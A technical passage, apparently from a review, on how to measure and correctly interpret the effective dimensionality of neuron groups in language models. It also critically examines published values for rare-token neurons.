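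The choice of measure also affected the result in a study of real models. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested whether the layers of a language model that best predict brain activity also have the highest dimension. They used brain scans of three people who had listened to 20 hours of podcasts, and measured each layer's dimension on 10,000 short passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the correlation between a layer's dimension and its success at predicting brain activity was 0.86 with a 99 per cent threshold dimension, but −0.05 with the participation ratio, which was not statistically significant. A researcher who had computed only the participation ratio would have concluded that the relationship fails in Pythia. In three OPT models, both measures gave correlations above 0.8.

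It is not entirely clear which measure the rare-token papers used. In the main text of the May paper, Liu and colleagues define effective dimensionality as a threshold dimension without giving the threshold, but in the appendix they say they computed it with the participation ratio. The September paper gives a threshold of 95 per cent. Until someone recomputes the May values, it is unsafe to compare them with the September values or to treat the two papers as repeated measurements of the same quantity. A group of 50 neurons has only 50 eigenvalues, so a study could publish them all and let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

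### Intrinsic dimension is a different quantity

All the measures so far count linear dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify a point on the surface where the data lie, even if that surface is curved. A thread wound into a coil has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since a single number gives the position along it, but it spans three linear dimensions.

A common estimator is TwoNN, which stands for "two nearest neighbours". For each token it takes the vector of activations and finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest vectors from other tokens. If the points are spread evenly within such a small neighbourhood, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows the distribution

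$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-I_d}, \qquad m \ge 1,$$

where $I_d$ is the intrinsic dimension. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. The estimator picks the value of $I_d$ that best fits all the observed ratios. Repeated passages cause trouble here, because two identical vectors make $r_1$ zero and leave the ratio undefined.

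Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared the two kinds of dimension on sentences they generated from controlled grammars. Their longest grammar had 12 word categories with 50 words each and produced 17-word sentences. Each sentence described a person with some profession doing something to an animal and then to another person. In one version, the researchers drew all 12 words independently. In three others, they grouped neighbouring categories in twos, threes or fours and chose the words in each group jointly, which left 6, 4 or 3 independent choices per sentence without changing how often any single word occurred. They also made a copy of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled.

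They ran the datasets through seven Pythia models, plus Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using five samples of 10,000 sequences for each dataset. For every layer, they took the residual stream at the last token and computed its intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) and its linear dimension (99 per cent threshold). The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, while the linear dimension was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the model's width. Both rose with the number of independent choices in the sentences.

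In the fully trained models, shuffling the text lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one. In ordinary sentences, the intrinsic dimension differed by about 25 between the datasets with 12 and 3 independent choices, and shuffling the text removed most of this gap. During training, the gap in shuffled text closed at around step 1,000, about when the models began to improve on language tasks.

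Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface form. They measured surface variety by compressing each dataset with gzip, since varied text compresses less. The rank correlation between compressed size and linear dimension was between 0.86 and 1 in seven of the nine models, but 0.47 in Pythia-70M and −0.50 in Pythia-160M. The correlation between compressed size and intrinsic dimension was between −0.36 and 0.05 in all nine.

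The link between linear dimension and surface variety is fairly well supported, though it rests on only eight kinds of dataset. The claim about meaning is less well supported. Shuffled sentences are unlike the models' training data, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to integrate them. The grammar also always puts a profession last, while a shuffled sequence can end with any of its words. This alone may make the vectors at the last position vary more, which would raise the linear dimension whether or not the sentence makes sense.

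Intrinsic dimension is a poor test of coordination in a group of neurons. If ten underlying properties of the text determined the activations of a whole layer, nearly any group of 50 neurons would have an intrinsic dimension of about 10, including groups whose neurons are barely correlated. The random control group and the rare-token group would get the same score. Intrinsic dimension is more useful as a supplement, because it can show that a group with high linear dimension still depends on few variables, as De and Chaudhuri found for curved codes in the brain.

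### The participation ratio of whole layers

Jha and Reagen measure all the neurons of a feed-forward layer at once and repeat the measurement throughout training. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models of 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. For each layer they computed one covariance matrix from the values before the nonlinearity and another from the activations after it, on the same tokens. They report the participation ratio with three companion measures:

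- Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank.
- Eigenvalue early enrichment measures how far the largest components run ahead of an even spread. If $S_k$ is the share of variance in the first $k$ components, it equals $\frac{2}{N}\sum_k (S_k - k/N)$. It is 0 when all components are equal and close to 1 when a single one holds all the variance.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the sorted shares before and after the nonlinearity. It is 0 when the two lists match and at most 0.69.

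The companion measures help because a change confined to small components can raise the entropy while barely changing the participation ratio. Neither of these two measures reflects the total amount of variance, since multiplying every eigenvalue by ten leaves both unchanged. The paper is therefore wrong to recommend the participation ratio over entropy when total variance matters, and a study that cares about total variance has to report it separately. The divergence compares sizes and ignores directions, so it can be 0 even when a nonlinearity has moved the variance into entirely different directions.

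The main finding is that the nonlinearity spreads variance across more directions. In standard GPT-2 models, the participation ratio and the entropy were higher after the nonlinearity than before it, and early enrichment was lower. This is partly because the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 layer are, before the nonlinearity, weighted sums of the same 768 inputs. At most 768 eigenvalues can therefore be nonzero, and the participation ratio cannot exceed 768. The nonlinearity removes that limit, and the median participation ratio across the layers after it was 1,002. However, in a GPT-2 model without normalisation layers, the GELU nonlinearity left the variance in the early layers concentrated in very few directions.

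The position of the normalisation made a large difference. The table gives median participation ratios after the nonlinearity for GPT-2 models that normalise before or after each block, with the dimension ratio in brackets.

| Neurons per layer | Normalisation before the block | Normalisation after the block |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 (0.38) | 95 (0.12) |
| 1,536 | 573 (0.37) | 142 (0.09) |
| 3,072 | 1,002 (0.33) | 240 (0.08) |
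| 6,144 | 1,822 (0.30) | 71 (0.01) |

Jha and Reagen also propose these measures as indicators of how well a model predicts text. Over the course of training, the participation ratio before the nonlinearity had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss at every width. Almost any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with a steadily falling loss, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They found similarly strong correlations across models of different widths, but wider layers tend to have both more dimensions and lower loss. In one of their comparisons, more dimensions did not mean better prediction. Among GPT-2 models with different constraints on the feed-forward weights, one with a participation ratio near 200 predicted text better than one with a ratio above 600 (a perplexity of 3.00 compared with 3.12, where lower is better).

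They found that in standard GPT-2 with GELU, the participation ratio after the nonlinearity was roughly twice as high for tokens late in the context as for early ones. This affects measurements of small groups, so a study that compares rare-token positions with common-token positions should draw both sets from similar places in their sequences.

The other result is that the whole-layer ratios lie between 0.30 and 0.38 with normalisation before the block. This is far below the ratios in the September rare-token paper, which are all above 0.7, but close to those in the appendix of the May paper, which run from 0.32 to 0.46. Neither comparison indicates how tightly the layers are coordinated. The September ratios come from a threshold dimension, and both papers measured much smaller groups of neurons, and group size strongly affects the participation ratio. If the neurons had equal variances,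 a participation ratio of 1,002 in a layer of 3,072 would correspond to a typical absolute correlation of 0.026. Fifty neurons drawn at random from that layer would then have a participation ratio of about 48 and a dimension ratio of 0.97.

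## Ruling out false reductions in dimensionality

A group of neurons can have a low effective dimensionality even when no two of them are correlated. This can happen simply because some neurons are barely active or the text is short. A single extreme token or repetitive passage can also lower the dimensionality by creating correlations in the recording. Most checks for these problems take little compute because they reuse the same activation matrix.

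### Unequal variances

A neuron that hardly varies adds little to the total variance, so it hardly counts as a direction. Let $v_i$ be the variance of neuron $i$, $\bar v$ the average variance in the group and $r_{ij}$ the correlation of neurons $i$ and $j$. Separating the diagonal of the covariance matrix from the other entries gives an exact identity for the participation ratio:

$$\frac{N}{\mathrm{PR}} = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{v_i v_j}{\bar v^2}\, r_{ij}^2.$$

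CV, the coefficient of variation of the variances, is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The last term sums the squared correlations, giving more weight to pairs with large variances, and is the only term that reflects coordination. When all variances are equal, CV is zero and the identity reduces to the simpler formula in the previous section.

Unequal variances can lower the effective dimensionality of a group of neurons even when the neurons are uncorrelated. For example, a group might have 80 independent neurons, 40 with variance 1 and 40 with variance 0.1. The total variance is 44, and 95 per cent of it is 41.8. The high-variance neurons supply 40 and 18 of the low-variance neurons supply the remaining 1.8, so the threshold dimension is 58, a ratio of 0.725. The participation ratio is $44^2/40.4$, or about 48. With equal variances, the threshold dimension would be 76 and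 the participation ratio 80. The group's threshold ratio is slightly below the 0.74 that Liu and colleagues reported for the rare-token neurons in Pythia-1.4B.

A less artificial spread of variances has the same effect. If the variances of uncorrelated neurons follow a lognormal distribution, the threshold ratio falls to 0.74 when about a third of the neurons have a standard deviation that differs from the median by more than a factor of 1.65. For a ratio of 0.89, the value for random neurons in the same model, the factor is only 1.23. A difference in spread could therefore produce the whole gap between the two groups. This explanation is plausible because ranking neurons by ablation favours those with large variance.

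Mazzucato and colleagues derived the corresponding result for brain cells. When the cells are uncorrelated but have unequal variances, the dimension still grows in proportion to the number of cells, with a slope of $1/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$ instead of 1.

Standardising each neuron (dividing its centred activations by their standard deviation) removes the problem. In the example, the two measures return to 76 and 80.

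Standardising also changes how much each neuron contributes to the participation ratio. Suppose the 40 quiet neurons are exact copies of one another and the loud ones are independent. The participation ratio is then 35 on the raw activations and 3.9 on the standardised ones. If the loud neurons are the copies and the quiet ones are independent, the values are 1.2 and 3.9. The raw value describes how the group's total variance is distributed, while the standardised value gives a barely active neuron the same weight as a very active one. A study should report both values.

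### The shuffle control

The shuffle control permutes each neuron's activations across tokens, independently of the other neurons. Each neuron keeps the same set of values, and therefore the same mean, variance and firing rate, but the shuffle removes all correlation between neurons except what arises by chance. The researcher recomputes the effective dimensionality after each of perhaps 100 shuffles.

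In the example of the loud and quiet neurons, the raw values stay at about 58 and 48 after shuffling, which shows that correlation did not cause the reduction. If the neurons were correlated, shuffling would raise the value. Dividing the original value by the average shuffled value summarizes the comparison. The ratio is about 1 for uncorrelated neurons, no matter how unequal their variances are.

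The neurons in a layer all receive the same input, so almost any group of them will have a lower dimension than its own shuffled versions. A value below 1 is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about rare tokens. The selected group must also fall further below its shuffled versions than random groups fall below theirs, so the researcher has to shuffle the random groups as well.

Mazzucato and colleagues instead built their surrogate data by grouping neurons recorded in different sessions, so the neurons could not share moment-to-moment fluctuations. They matched the group sizes and the number of trials, and left out 8 of 167 neurons because their variance exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations. To test single pairs, they compared each correlation with 200 shuffled ones and called it significant at the 5 per cent level if no more than 10 of those were larger in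 absolute value.

### Outlier neurons and outlier tokens

A single neuron with a very large variance can dominate the participation ratio. If one of 80 independent neurons has a standard deviation 10 times that of the others, the participation ratio drops from 80 to 3.2, while the threshold dimension only drops from 76 to 72. If its standard deviation is 40 times that of the others, the neuron holds more than 95 per cent of the variance and both measures are about 1.

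Extreme cases of this kind occur in real models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 language models and counted the principal components needed to explain a set share of the variance in the residual stream. The table gives the number of components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance in six of the models.

| Model | Width of the residual stream | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
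|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

The collapse to one component coincides with outlier dimensions, a few entries of the residual stream that take very large values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest absolute activation in the middle layers is about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, which has no collapse, the largest values grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers.

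These middle layers carry more than one signal, even with a count of 1. Halfway through Pythia-6.9B, a small classifier trained on the residual stream still identified a word's inflection with 97 per cent accuracy and its dictionary form, out of thousands, with 82 per cent. The second result would hardly be possible if the vectors differed in only one direction. The information lies in directions with little variance compared with the outliers.

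Li and Subramani measured the residual stream, so their counts do not apply to MLP neurons, but they do show that a low count may mean little, sometimes even in the final layer. To check an MLP layer, a researcher can measure the most variable neuron's share of the total variance and see whether the first principal component consists almost entirely of one neuron. Standardising the activations or leaving that neuron out removes the effect. A neuron with a very high but constant activation needs no special treatment, because centring removes the constant.

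Outlier tokens are harder to rule out as a cause of low dimensionality. Suppose 80 independent neurons have variance 1 over 1,000 tokens, except that on one token every neuron has an activation of 30. That token alone raises the correlation of every pair to about 0.47 and lowers the participation ratio to about 4. Standardising doesn't help, because the neurons already have equal variances. The shuffle control doesn't help either. It scatters the 30s over different tokens, which raises the participation ratio back to about 74 and makes the original value of 4 look like strong coordination.

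To test whether a few extreme tokens cause the reduction, researchers can recompute the dimension without them, for example by removing the 0.1 per cent of tokens with the largest total squared activation. They can also replace each activation by its rank among that neuron's activations, so that an outlier counts only as the highest value, however large it is. If the reduction disappears with either method, researchers should report which tokens caused it. These tokens may share a position, such as the first in each sequence.

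### Too few tokens

Two independent neurons almost never have a measured correlation of exactly zero. Over $T$ tokens, their squared correlation averages $1/(T-1)$, so a typical correlation at 100 tokens is about 0.1. One correlation of that size barely changes the measured dimensionality, but 80 neurons form 3,160 pairs, and the chance correlations across all of them lower it.

Mazzucato and colleagues derived a formula for the expected participation ratio in a finite sample. For independent neurons with equal variances and normally distributed activity, it reduces to approximately

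$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PR}] \approx \frac{N}{1 + (N+1)/(T-1)}.$$

Chance correlations also falsely lower the threshold dimension by making some eigenvalues larger and others smaller. The threshold values below follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from independent data. All values are approximate and refer to 80 independent neurons.

| Tokens | Participation ratio | Threshold dimension (95%) |
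|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 54 |
| 360 | 65 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 25,000 | 80 | 76 |

At 25,000 tokens, the bias is negligible for a group of this size, at least if the tokens are independent. But a study that keeps only the positions before rare tokens may have far fewer rows, because the rarest 15 per cent of the vocabulary accounts for only about 360 tokens in a sample of that length. If the researcher compared those positions with 20,000 positions before common tokens, the same independent neurons would seem to have a fifth fewer dimensions before rare tokens. Both conditions therefore need the same number of rows. When Mazzucato and colleagues compared activity before and after a taste stimulus, they likewise matched the number and length of the trials.

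A small sample can hide a real difference in dimensionality between two groups of neurons, as well as create a false one. When both groups are recorded on the same tokens, the bias lowers the larger participation ratio more, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose each group has 80 neurons, and the true participation ratio is 40 for the first group and 80 for the second, whose neurons are independent. With 100 tokens, the measured values are roughly 29 and 44, so the first group appears to have about two thirds of the second group's dimensionality instead of half.

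### Correcting the participation ratio

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, treat an activation matrix as a sample in two senses: its rows come from a much larger set of possible inputs, and its columns from a larger population of neurons. If $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the complete, unobserved matrix, the measured value follows approximately

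$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}\right] \approx \frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The smallest of the three numbers matters most, as with electrical resistors in parallel, which combine by the same rule. The law assumes that all three numbers are large, that every token evokes about the same total activity, and that every neuron has about the same total activity. If neurons differ in total activity, $1/N$ becomes $(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)/N$, which is the variance term of the identity above.

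The bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some observations by themselves. Suppose a fair coin flip counts as +1 or −1. The true mean is 0, so its square is also 0. But squaring the mean of 100 flips gives 0.01 on average, because the calculation includes 100 products of a flip with itself, each equal to 1. Averaging only the products of two different flips gives the correct value of 0 on average.

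The corrected estimator applies this idea to both halves of the participation ratio. Its numerator and denominator are averages of products of four activations, and Chun and colleagues average only over products in which tokens that should be independent are in fact different ones. Each half is then free of bias. Their ratio still has a slight bias, which is usually negligible by comparison. The estimator needs at least four tokens and takes about as long to compute as the ordinary formula. It comes in three main versions:

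- Row correction removes the bias from sampling tokens.
- Column correction removes the bias from sampling neurons.
- The full correction removes both.

The row correction is the right one here because the 50 or 80 rare-token neurons are the whole population of interest, and the researcher has recorded all of them. The full correction estimates what the dimension would be with infinitely many neurons of the same kind. For independent neurons that dimension is infinite, so the denominator of the estimator averages zero and the estimate can be enormous or even negative. Subtracting $1/T$ from the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio gives a rough check on the row correction. For the 80 neurons on 100 tokens, this raises the participation ratio from 44 to about 79.

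Chun and colleagues first tested the full correction on simulated neurons that depended on 50 hidden variables plus a little noise. The correction recovered the dimension of 50 over wide ranges of sample size. Without it, the scaling law implies an estimate of only about 29 for 200 inputs and 100 neurons.

They then recorded the layers of a language model, the Llama 3 base model, as vectors of 4,096 entries. They used 483 sentences from FLORES+, a translation benchmark, in each of nine languages (English, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish, Kazakh and Greek) and took the vector at the last token of each sentence. For the final layer, they computed the dimension in each language from random subsets of the sentences, with 50 subsets of each size, and averaged over the languages. The uncorrected value depended heavily on the number of sentences. Correcting only for neurons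 made hardly any difference, as expected when every entry of the vector is available, while correcting only for rows worked as well as the full correction.

With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected formula considerably underestimated the dimension in every layer, because 48 centred rows span at most 47 directions. It preserved the overall pattern, a rise towards the middle layers followed by a fall, but concealed finer differences between layers. Small samples can therefore be good enough for ranking layers that differ greatly, but not for comparing dimension ratios across studies. Because the true dimension of these layers is unknown, the experiment shows only that the corrected estimate is stable. The evidence that it is accurate comes from the simulation.

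The estimator corrects only the participation ratio. For a threshold dimension, the practical options are to record more tokens or to compare groups on the same tokens.

### Group size

At a fixed level of correlation, the participation ratio divided by $N$ falls as the group grows. Comparing a group of 100 neurons with random groups of 50 would therefore show a reduction even if the neurons in the larger group were no more correlated than those in the random groups.

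The simplest remedy is to make both groups the same size, drawing random subsets of the larger one if necessary. When the sizes have to differ, it is better to compare the mean squared correlation, after subtracting the $1/(T-1)$ expected by chance. With equal variances, its reciprocal is approximately the $\gamma$ of the scaling law, so the full correction is useful here, as long as the correlations are clearly above zero.

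When every pair of neurons is equally correlated, the threshold ratio barely depends on group size, but it changes in large steps when the group is small. Fifteen independent neurons with equal variances need all 15 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, a ratio of 1, while 20 need 19, a ratio of 0.95. In a plateau of 15 to 20 neurons, needing one more or one fewer component changes the ratio by 0.05 to 0.07.

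### Neurons that rarely fire

When neurons fire rarely, a single document can create a correlation between them. Suppose two neurons each fire on 25 of 25,000 tokens, and the only tokens on which both fire are 10 in one software licence. Their correlation is about 0.4, but it drops to practically zero if the licence is removed.

Standardising makes this worse. If a neuron fires on only one of 25,000 tokens, its standardised activation on that token is about 158, and two neurons that fire only on that token have a correlation of 1. A neuron whose activation never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so it cannot be standardised and has to be left out of the count $N$.

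The derivation by Chun and colleagues shows roughly how much the effective sample shrinks when a whole group of neurons has its activity concentrated on a few tokens. In its general form, the term $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, becomes $1/(T\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the effective fraction of tokens that evoke a large response across the group. If all the activity occurs on 2 per cent of the tokens, 25,000 tokens count as only 500.

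Rare firing can also hide coordination. If two neurons each fire on one token in a thousand and never on the same token, their correlation is only −0.001, even if each reliably excludes the other, so no measure based on covariance will detect the exclusion.

The researcher should set a minimum number of firings per neuron before looking at the dimension, define what counts as firing (for instance, any activation above zero) and report how many neurons the rule excludes. Mazzucato and colleagues used a similar rule in neuroscience, excluding neurons whose peak rate was below one spike per second. They also excluded cells that probably responded to touch, then kept only groups of at least three neurons recorded together, which left 167 of the original 299 neurons.

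### Tokens from the same passage

All the formulas for finite samples assume that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. A neuron that responds to legal language may be active throughout a contract, so hundreds of rows from that contract add little more information than one.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a share $s$ of each neuron's variance comes from differences between passages and the rest varies independently from token to token. With $M$ passages of equal length, two unrelated neurons have an expected squared correlation of about

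$$\frac{s^2}{M-1} + \frac{1-s^2}{T}.$$

A sample of 25,088 tokens split into sequences of 256 would contain 98 passages. If $s$ is 0.3, the expected squared correlation is about 0.00096, 24 times what independent tokens would give. The sample is then equivalent to about 1,000 independent tokens, and the participation ratio of 80 unrelated neurons falls from 80 to about 74. If differences between passages accounted for all the variance, the sample would be equivalent to only 98 independent tokens, and the participation ratio would be about 44.

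The ordinary shuffle control does not detect this problem, because it breaks up the passages along with the correlations. The dimensionality of the shuffled data is then too high, and unrelated neurons look coordinated by comparison. A better control shuffles the order of whole passages separately for each neuron and keeps the tokens within each passage in sequence. Each neuron still stays active for long stretches, but no longer in the same passages as the other neurons. This shuffle also preserves correlations that arise because several neurons change with position in the sequence, so the control accounts for them.

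The row correction needs a similar change, because two different tokens from the same contract are still not independent. It should combine only tokens from different passages. Sampling more passages is better still. Ten positions from each of 2,500 passages also give 25,000 rows, but in the example they are equivalent to nearly 14,000 independent tokens instead of 1,000. The model still reads each passage in full, but the researcher records fewer positions from it.

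The researcher also has to compute error bars over whole passages, and can do so by leaving out one passage at a time and measuring how much the dimension changes. The bootstrap, which draws passages at random with replacement, is less suitable because repeating some passages and omitting others lowers the dimension.

### A protocol for measuring and reporting

1. Select the neurons on one set of documents and record their activations on another. Report the numbers of neurons, tokens and passages, and the rule for choosing positions.
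2. List each neuron's variance and number of firings. Exclude constant neurons and those below the minimum set in advance. Report the coefficient of variation of the variances and the largest neuron's share of the total.
3. Compute the 95 per cent threshold dimension and the row-corrected participation ratio, both on raw and on standardised activations.
4. Repeat the calculation on at least 100 shuffles of single tokens and 100 shuffles of whole passages.
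5. Apply steps 2 to 4 to at least 100 random control groups of the same size on the same tokens, and to a group matched on variance and firing rate.
6. Recompute the results without the most variable neuron, without the most extreme tokens and without each passage in turn.
7. Publish all the eigenvalues for the selected group and the controls, along with the full range of the control values as well as their average.

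The main comparison uses standardised activations. It divides each group's dimension by its average dimension after shuffling whole passages, then ranks the selected group against the random ones. The selected group would rank below all 100 of them by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If its dimension is low only on raw activations, unequal variances are the likely cause. If its dimension is low compared with the random groups but not with the matched group, the reduction probably goes with high variance or a particular firing rate, and may be unrelated to rare tokens.

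## Measurements on rare-token neurons

Liu and her co-authors published effective dimensionality values for rare-token neurons in two papers, in May and September 2025. The papers together cover eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and in all eight the rare-token neurons had a lower value than random neurons. The size and cause of the difference are unclear, partly because the May paper's descriptions of the measurement are inconsistent.

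### The September values

The September ratios from Liu and colleagues use the 95 per cent threshold dimension.

| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Independent neurons with equal variances would score about 0.95 on this measure. In Pythia-2.8B, the rare-token neurons score 0.23 below that and the random neurons 0.06 below, so about three quarters of the rare-token neurons' shortfall is specific to that group, compared with only about a quarter in GPT-2 Large.

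The table omits group sizes, but Liu and colleagues put the plateau at around 1 per cent of the layer, which would be about 50 neurons in GPT-2 Large and 100 in Pythia-2.8B. At those sizes, the differences between rare-token and random neurons are two or three principal components in GPT-2 Large and about 17 in Pythia-2.8B. The random neurons of GPT-2 Large also score almost as low as the rare-token neurons of GPT-2 XL. It is hard to say whether the GPT-2 Large result is more than noise without knowing how much random groups vary within one model.

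Liu and colleagues conclude that specialisation becomes stronger as models grow, and the difference does increase with size in both families. A larger group of neurons can't explain the increase from Pythia-1B to Pythia-1.4B, because their final layers have the same width. However, the trend rests on only two or three models per family, and the May values for GPT-2 do not follow it.

### The May values

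In May, Liu and colleagues measured the boosting and suppressing groups of rare-token neurons separately in each of five models. The table shows each group's dimension ratio as a percentage, with the mean correlation between its neurons in brackets. Each group had 50 neurons, at least for the correlations.

| Model | Boosting | Suppressing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 33.5 (0.028) | 32.6 (0.045) | 36.2 (0.011) |
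| Pythia-410M | 33.0 (0.036) | 32.2 (0.052) | 37.3 (0.007) |
| GPT-2 Small | 37.0 (0.017) | 40.0 (0.019) | 45.0 (0.017) |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.0 (0.004) | 43.0 (0.011) | 46.0 (0.012) |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.0 (0.036) | 42.0 (0.016) | 46.0 (−0.007) |

All ten rare-token groups have a lower ratio than the random group of the same model, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. In the main text, Liu and colleagues summarise the result as 0.49 for rare-token neurons and 0.56 for random ones, with a t-test giving p < 0.05. These figures can't be values from the table or averages of them, since every value in the table is below 0.49. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the test compared groups, models or repeated samples.

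The table may mix the paper's two measures, the threshold dimension from the main text and the participation ratio from the appendix. All nine GPT-2 values are whole numbers, which participation ratios almost never are. Threshold dimensions always are, so the values could be counts of components out of 50, mistakenly entered in a table of percentages. They are unlikely to be threshold ratios expressed as percentages, because those would all be even for a single group of 50, and the table includes 37, 43 and 45.

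If the GPT-2 XL values are counts, they correspond to ratios of 0.80 and 0.84 for the rare-token groups and 0.92 for the random group, close to the September values of 0.81 and 0.90. For GPT-2 Large, the same conversion gives 0.86 and 0.92, well above the September values of 0.77 and 0.82. The evidence that the values are counts is mixed, and the GPT-2 values may just be rounded. Comparing the GPT-2 rows with the Pythia rows is unsafe until someone checks.

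### A cosine similarity of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.04

The May paper also reports an average cosine similarity between neurons' activations of 0.41 ± 0.12 within the boosting and suppressing groups, 0.32 ± 0.09 between the two groups, and 0.03 ± 0.04 among random neurons. The mean correlations within the same kinds of group are only 0.004 to 0.052, which suggests much less coordination than a cosine similarity of 0.41 does.

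The two measures differ only in that correlation subtracts each neuron's mean first. Liu and colleagues define cosine similarity on the activations themselves, without subtracting the mean. If two neurons have correlation $r$, and each has a mean activation of $m$ standard deviations, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r + m^2}{1 + m^2}.$$

Two neurons with a correlation of 0.03 have a cosine similarity of 0.41 if each has a mean activation of 0.8 standard deviations. Two neurons that are either off (0) or on (1) and fire independently, each on 41 per cent of tokens, have a correlation of zero and a cosine similarity equal to their firing rate, 0.41.

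Some neurons in final layers are active even more often. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* identifies seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on about 75 per cent of tokens on average. It is unknown whether they are also rare-token neurons.

The participation ratio is another reason not to read 0.41 as a correlation. If every pair among 50 neurons had a correlation of 0.41, their participation ratio would be at most 5.4, or 11 per cent of the group size. The participation ratios of the Pythia groups in the May table are at least 32 per cent of the group size.

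Uncentred activations are therefore a likely explanation for the gap. This is unconfirmed because Liu and colleagues don't name the model used for the cosine values, which may come from different tokens or a different set of models. If the explanation is right, the high cosine similarity shows that rare-token neurons are active more often than random neurons, but gives little evidence about whether they are active at the same time. Recomputing the similarity after subtracting each neuron's mean, which the researchers already need for mean ablation, would show whether this explanation is right.

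### What the correlations support

The mean correlation within the rare-token groups is higher than in the random controls in both Pythia models and GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Small, the boosting group has the same mean correlation as the random group, and in GPT-2 Large the mean is lower in both rare-token groups than in the random group. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlations within the rare-token groups as consistently higher.

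Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that rare-token neurons avoid co-activation with other neurons. Avoidance should produce clearly negative correlations, but the mean correlations between rare-token and random neurons range from −0.004 to 0.006, which indicates near-independence, at least on average. Two random groups correlate slightly more strongly with each other in every model, at 0.007 to 0.023, so there is a small difference in the direction the abstract describes.

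Correlations between boosting and suppressing neurons (0.010 to 0.040) are about as strong as those within each group. The two groups seem to form a single, weakly correlated population, even though they push the probability of rare tokens in opposite directions. One possible reason is that both respond to the model's uncertainty but have opposite effects on the output. Stolfo and colleagues found that the more uncertain Pythia-410M is about the next token, the closer its prediction comes to the overall token frequencies. Some frequency neurons in the final layer strengthen this tendency, and others counteract it. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), the token frequencies correspond to a single direction in the unembedding matrix, and frequency neurons act by writing along it.

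Any such common signal would have to be weak. If a signal affects all neurons in a group equally and is the only source of correlation, its share of each neuron's variance equals the correlation between any two of the neurons. This share is about 5 per cent in the most correlated group of the May table.

### What could lower the dimension this far

Correlations of this size can't produce the reported participation ratios by themselves. In Pythia-410M, the boosting group has a mean correlation of 0.036. If all 50 neurons had equal variance and every pair had that correlation, the participation ratio would be 47, or 94 per cent of the number of neurons, but the reported value is 33 per cent. Even a uniform correlation of 0.052, the highest mean in the table, would only lower the ratio to 88 per cent.

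The correlations could instead vary widely around a small mean, because the participation ratio depends on their squares, but this is hard to believe of the random neurons. With equal variances, a ratio of 33 per cent requires a typical absolute correlation of about 0.20, and the random group's 37.3 per cent requires about 0.19. The random group's mean correlation is only 0.007, so sizeable positive and negative correlations would have to cancel almost exactly. But two neurons that are usually off can't have a strongly negative correlation. For on-off neurons with equal firing rates, even −0.2 is possible only if they fire on at least a sixth of all tokens.

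Unequal variances are a simpler explanation. If the neurons were uncorrelated, the ratio would be 33 per cent when the coefficient of variation of their variances is 1.42, and 37.3 per cent when it is 1.30. A slightly wider spread of variances in the selected group, which selection by ablation could easily cause, would then explain the whole difference between the groups.

An error in centring could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues describe each neuron as a vector of activations across tokens, but don't say whether the columns of the table they analysed were neurons or tokens. Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean of every column. If the columns are tokens, it subtracts the group's average on each token, which removes any signal common to the whole group and leaves the differences between the neurons' means in place. Suppose 50 independent neurons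 have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are spread with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their participation ratio would be about 16, or 33 per cent of the number of neurons, instead of the correct 50. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but anyone repeating the analysis should check for it.

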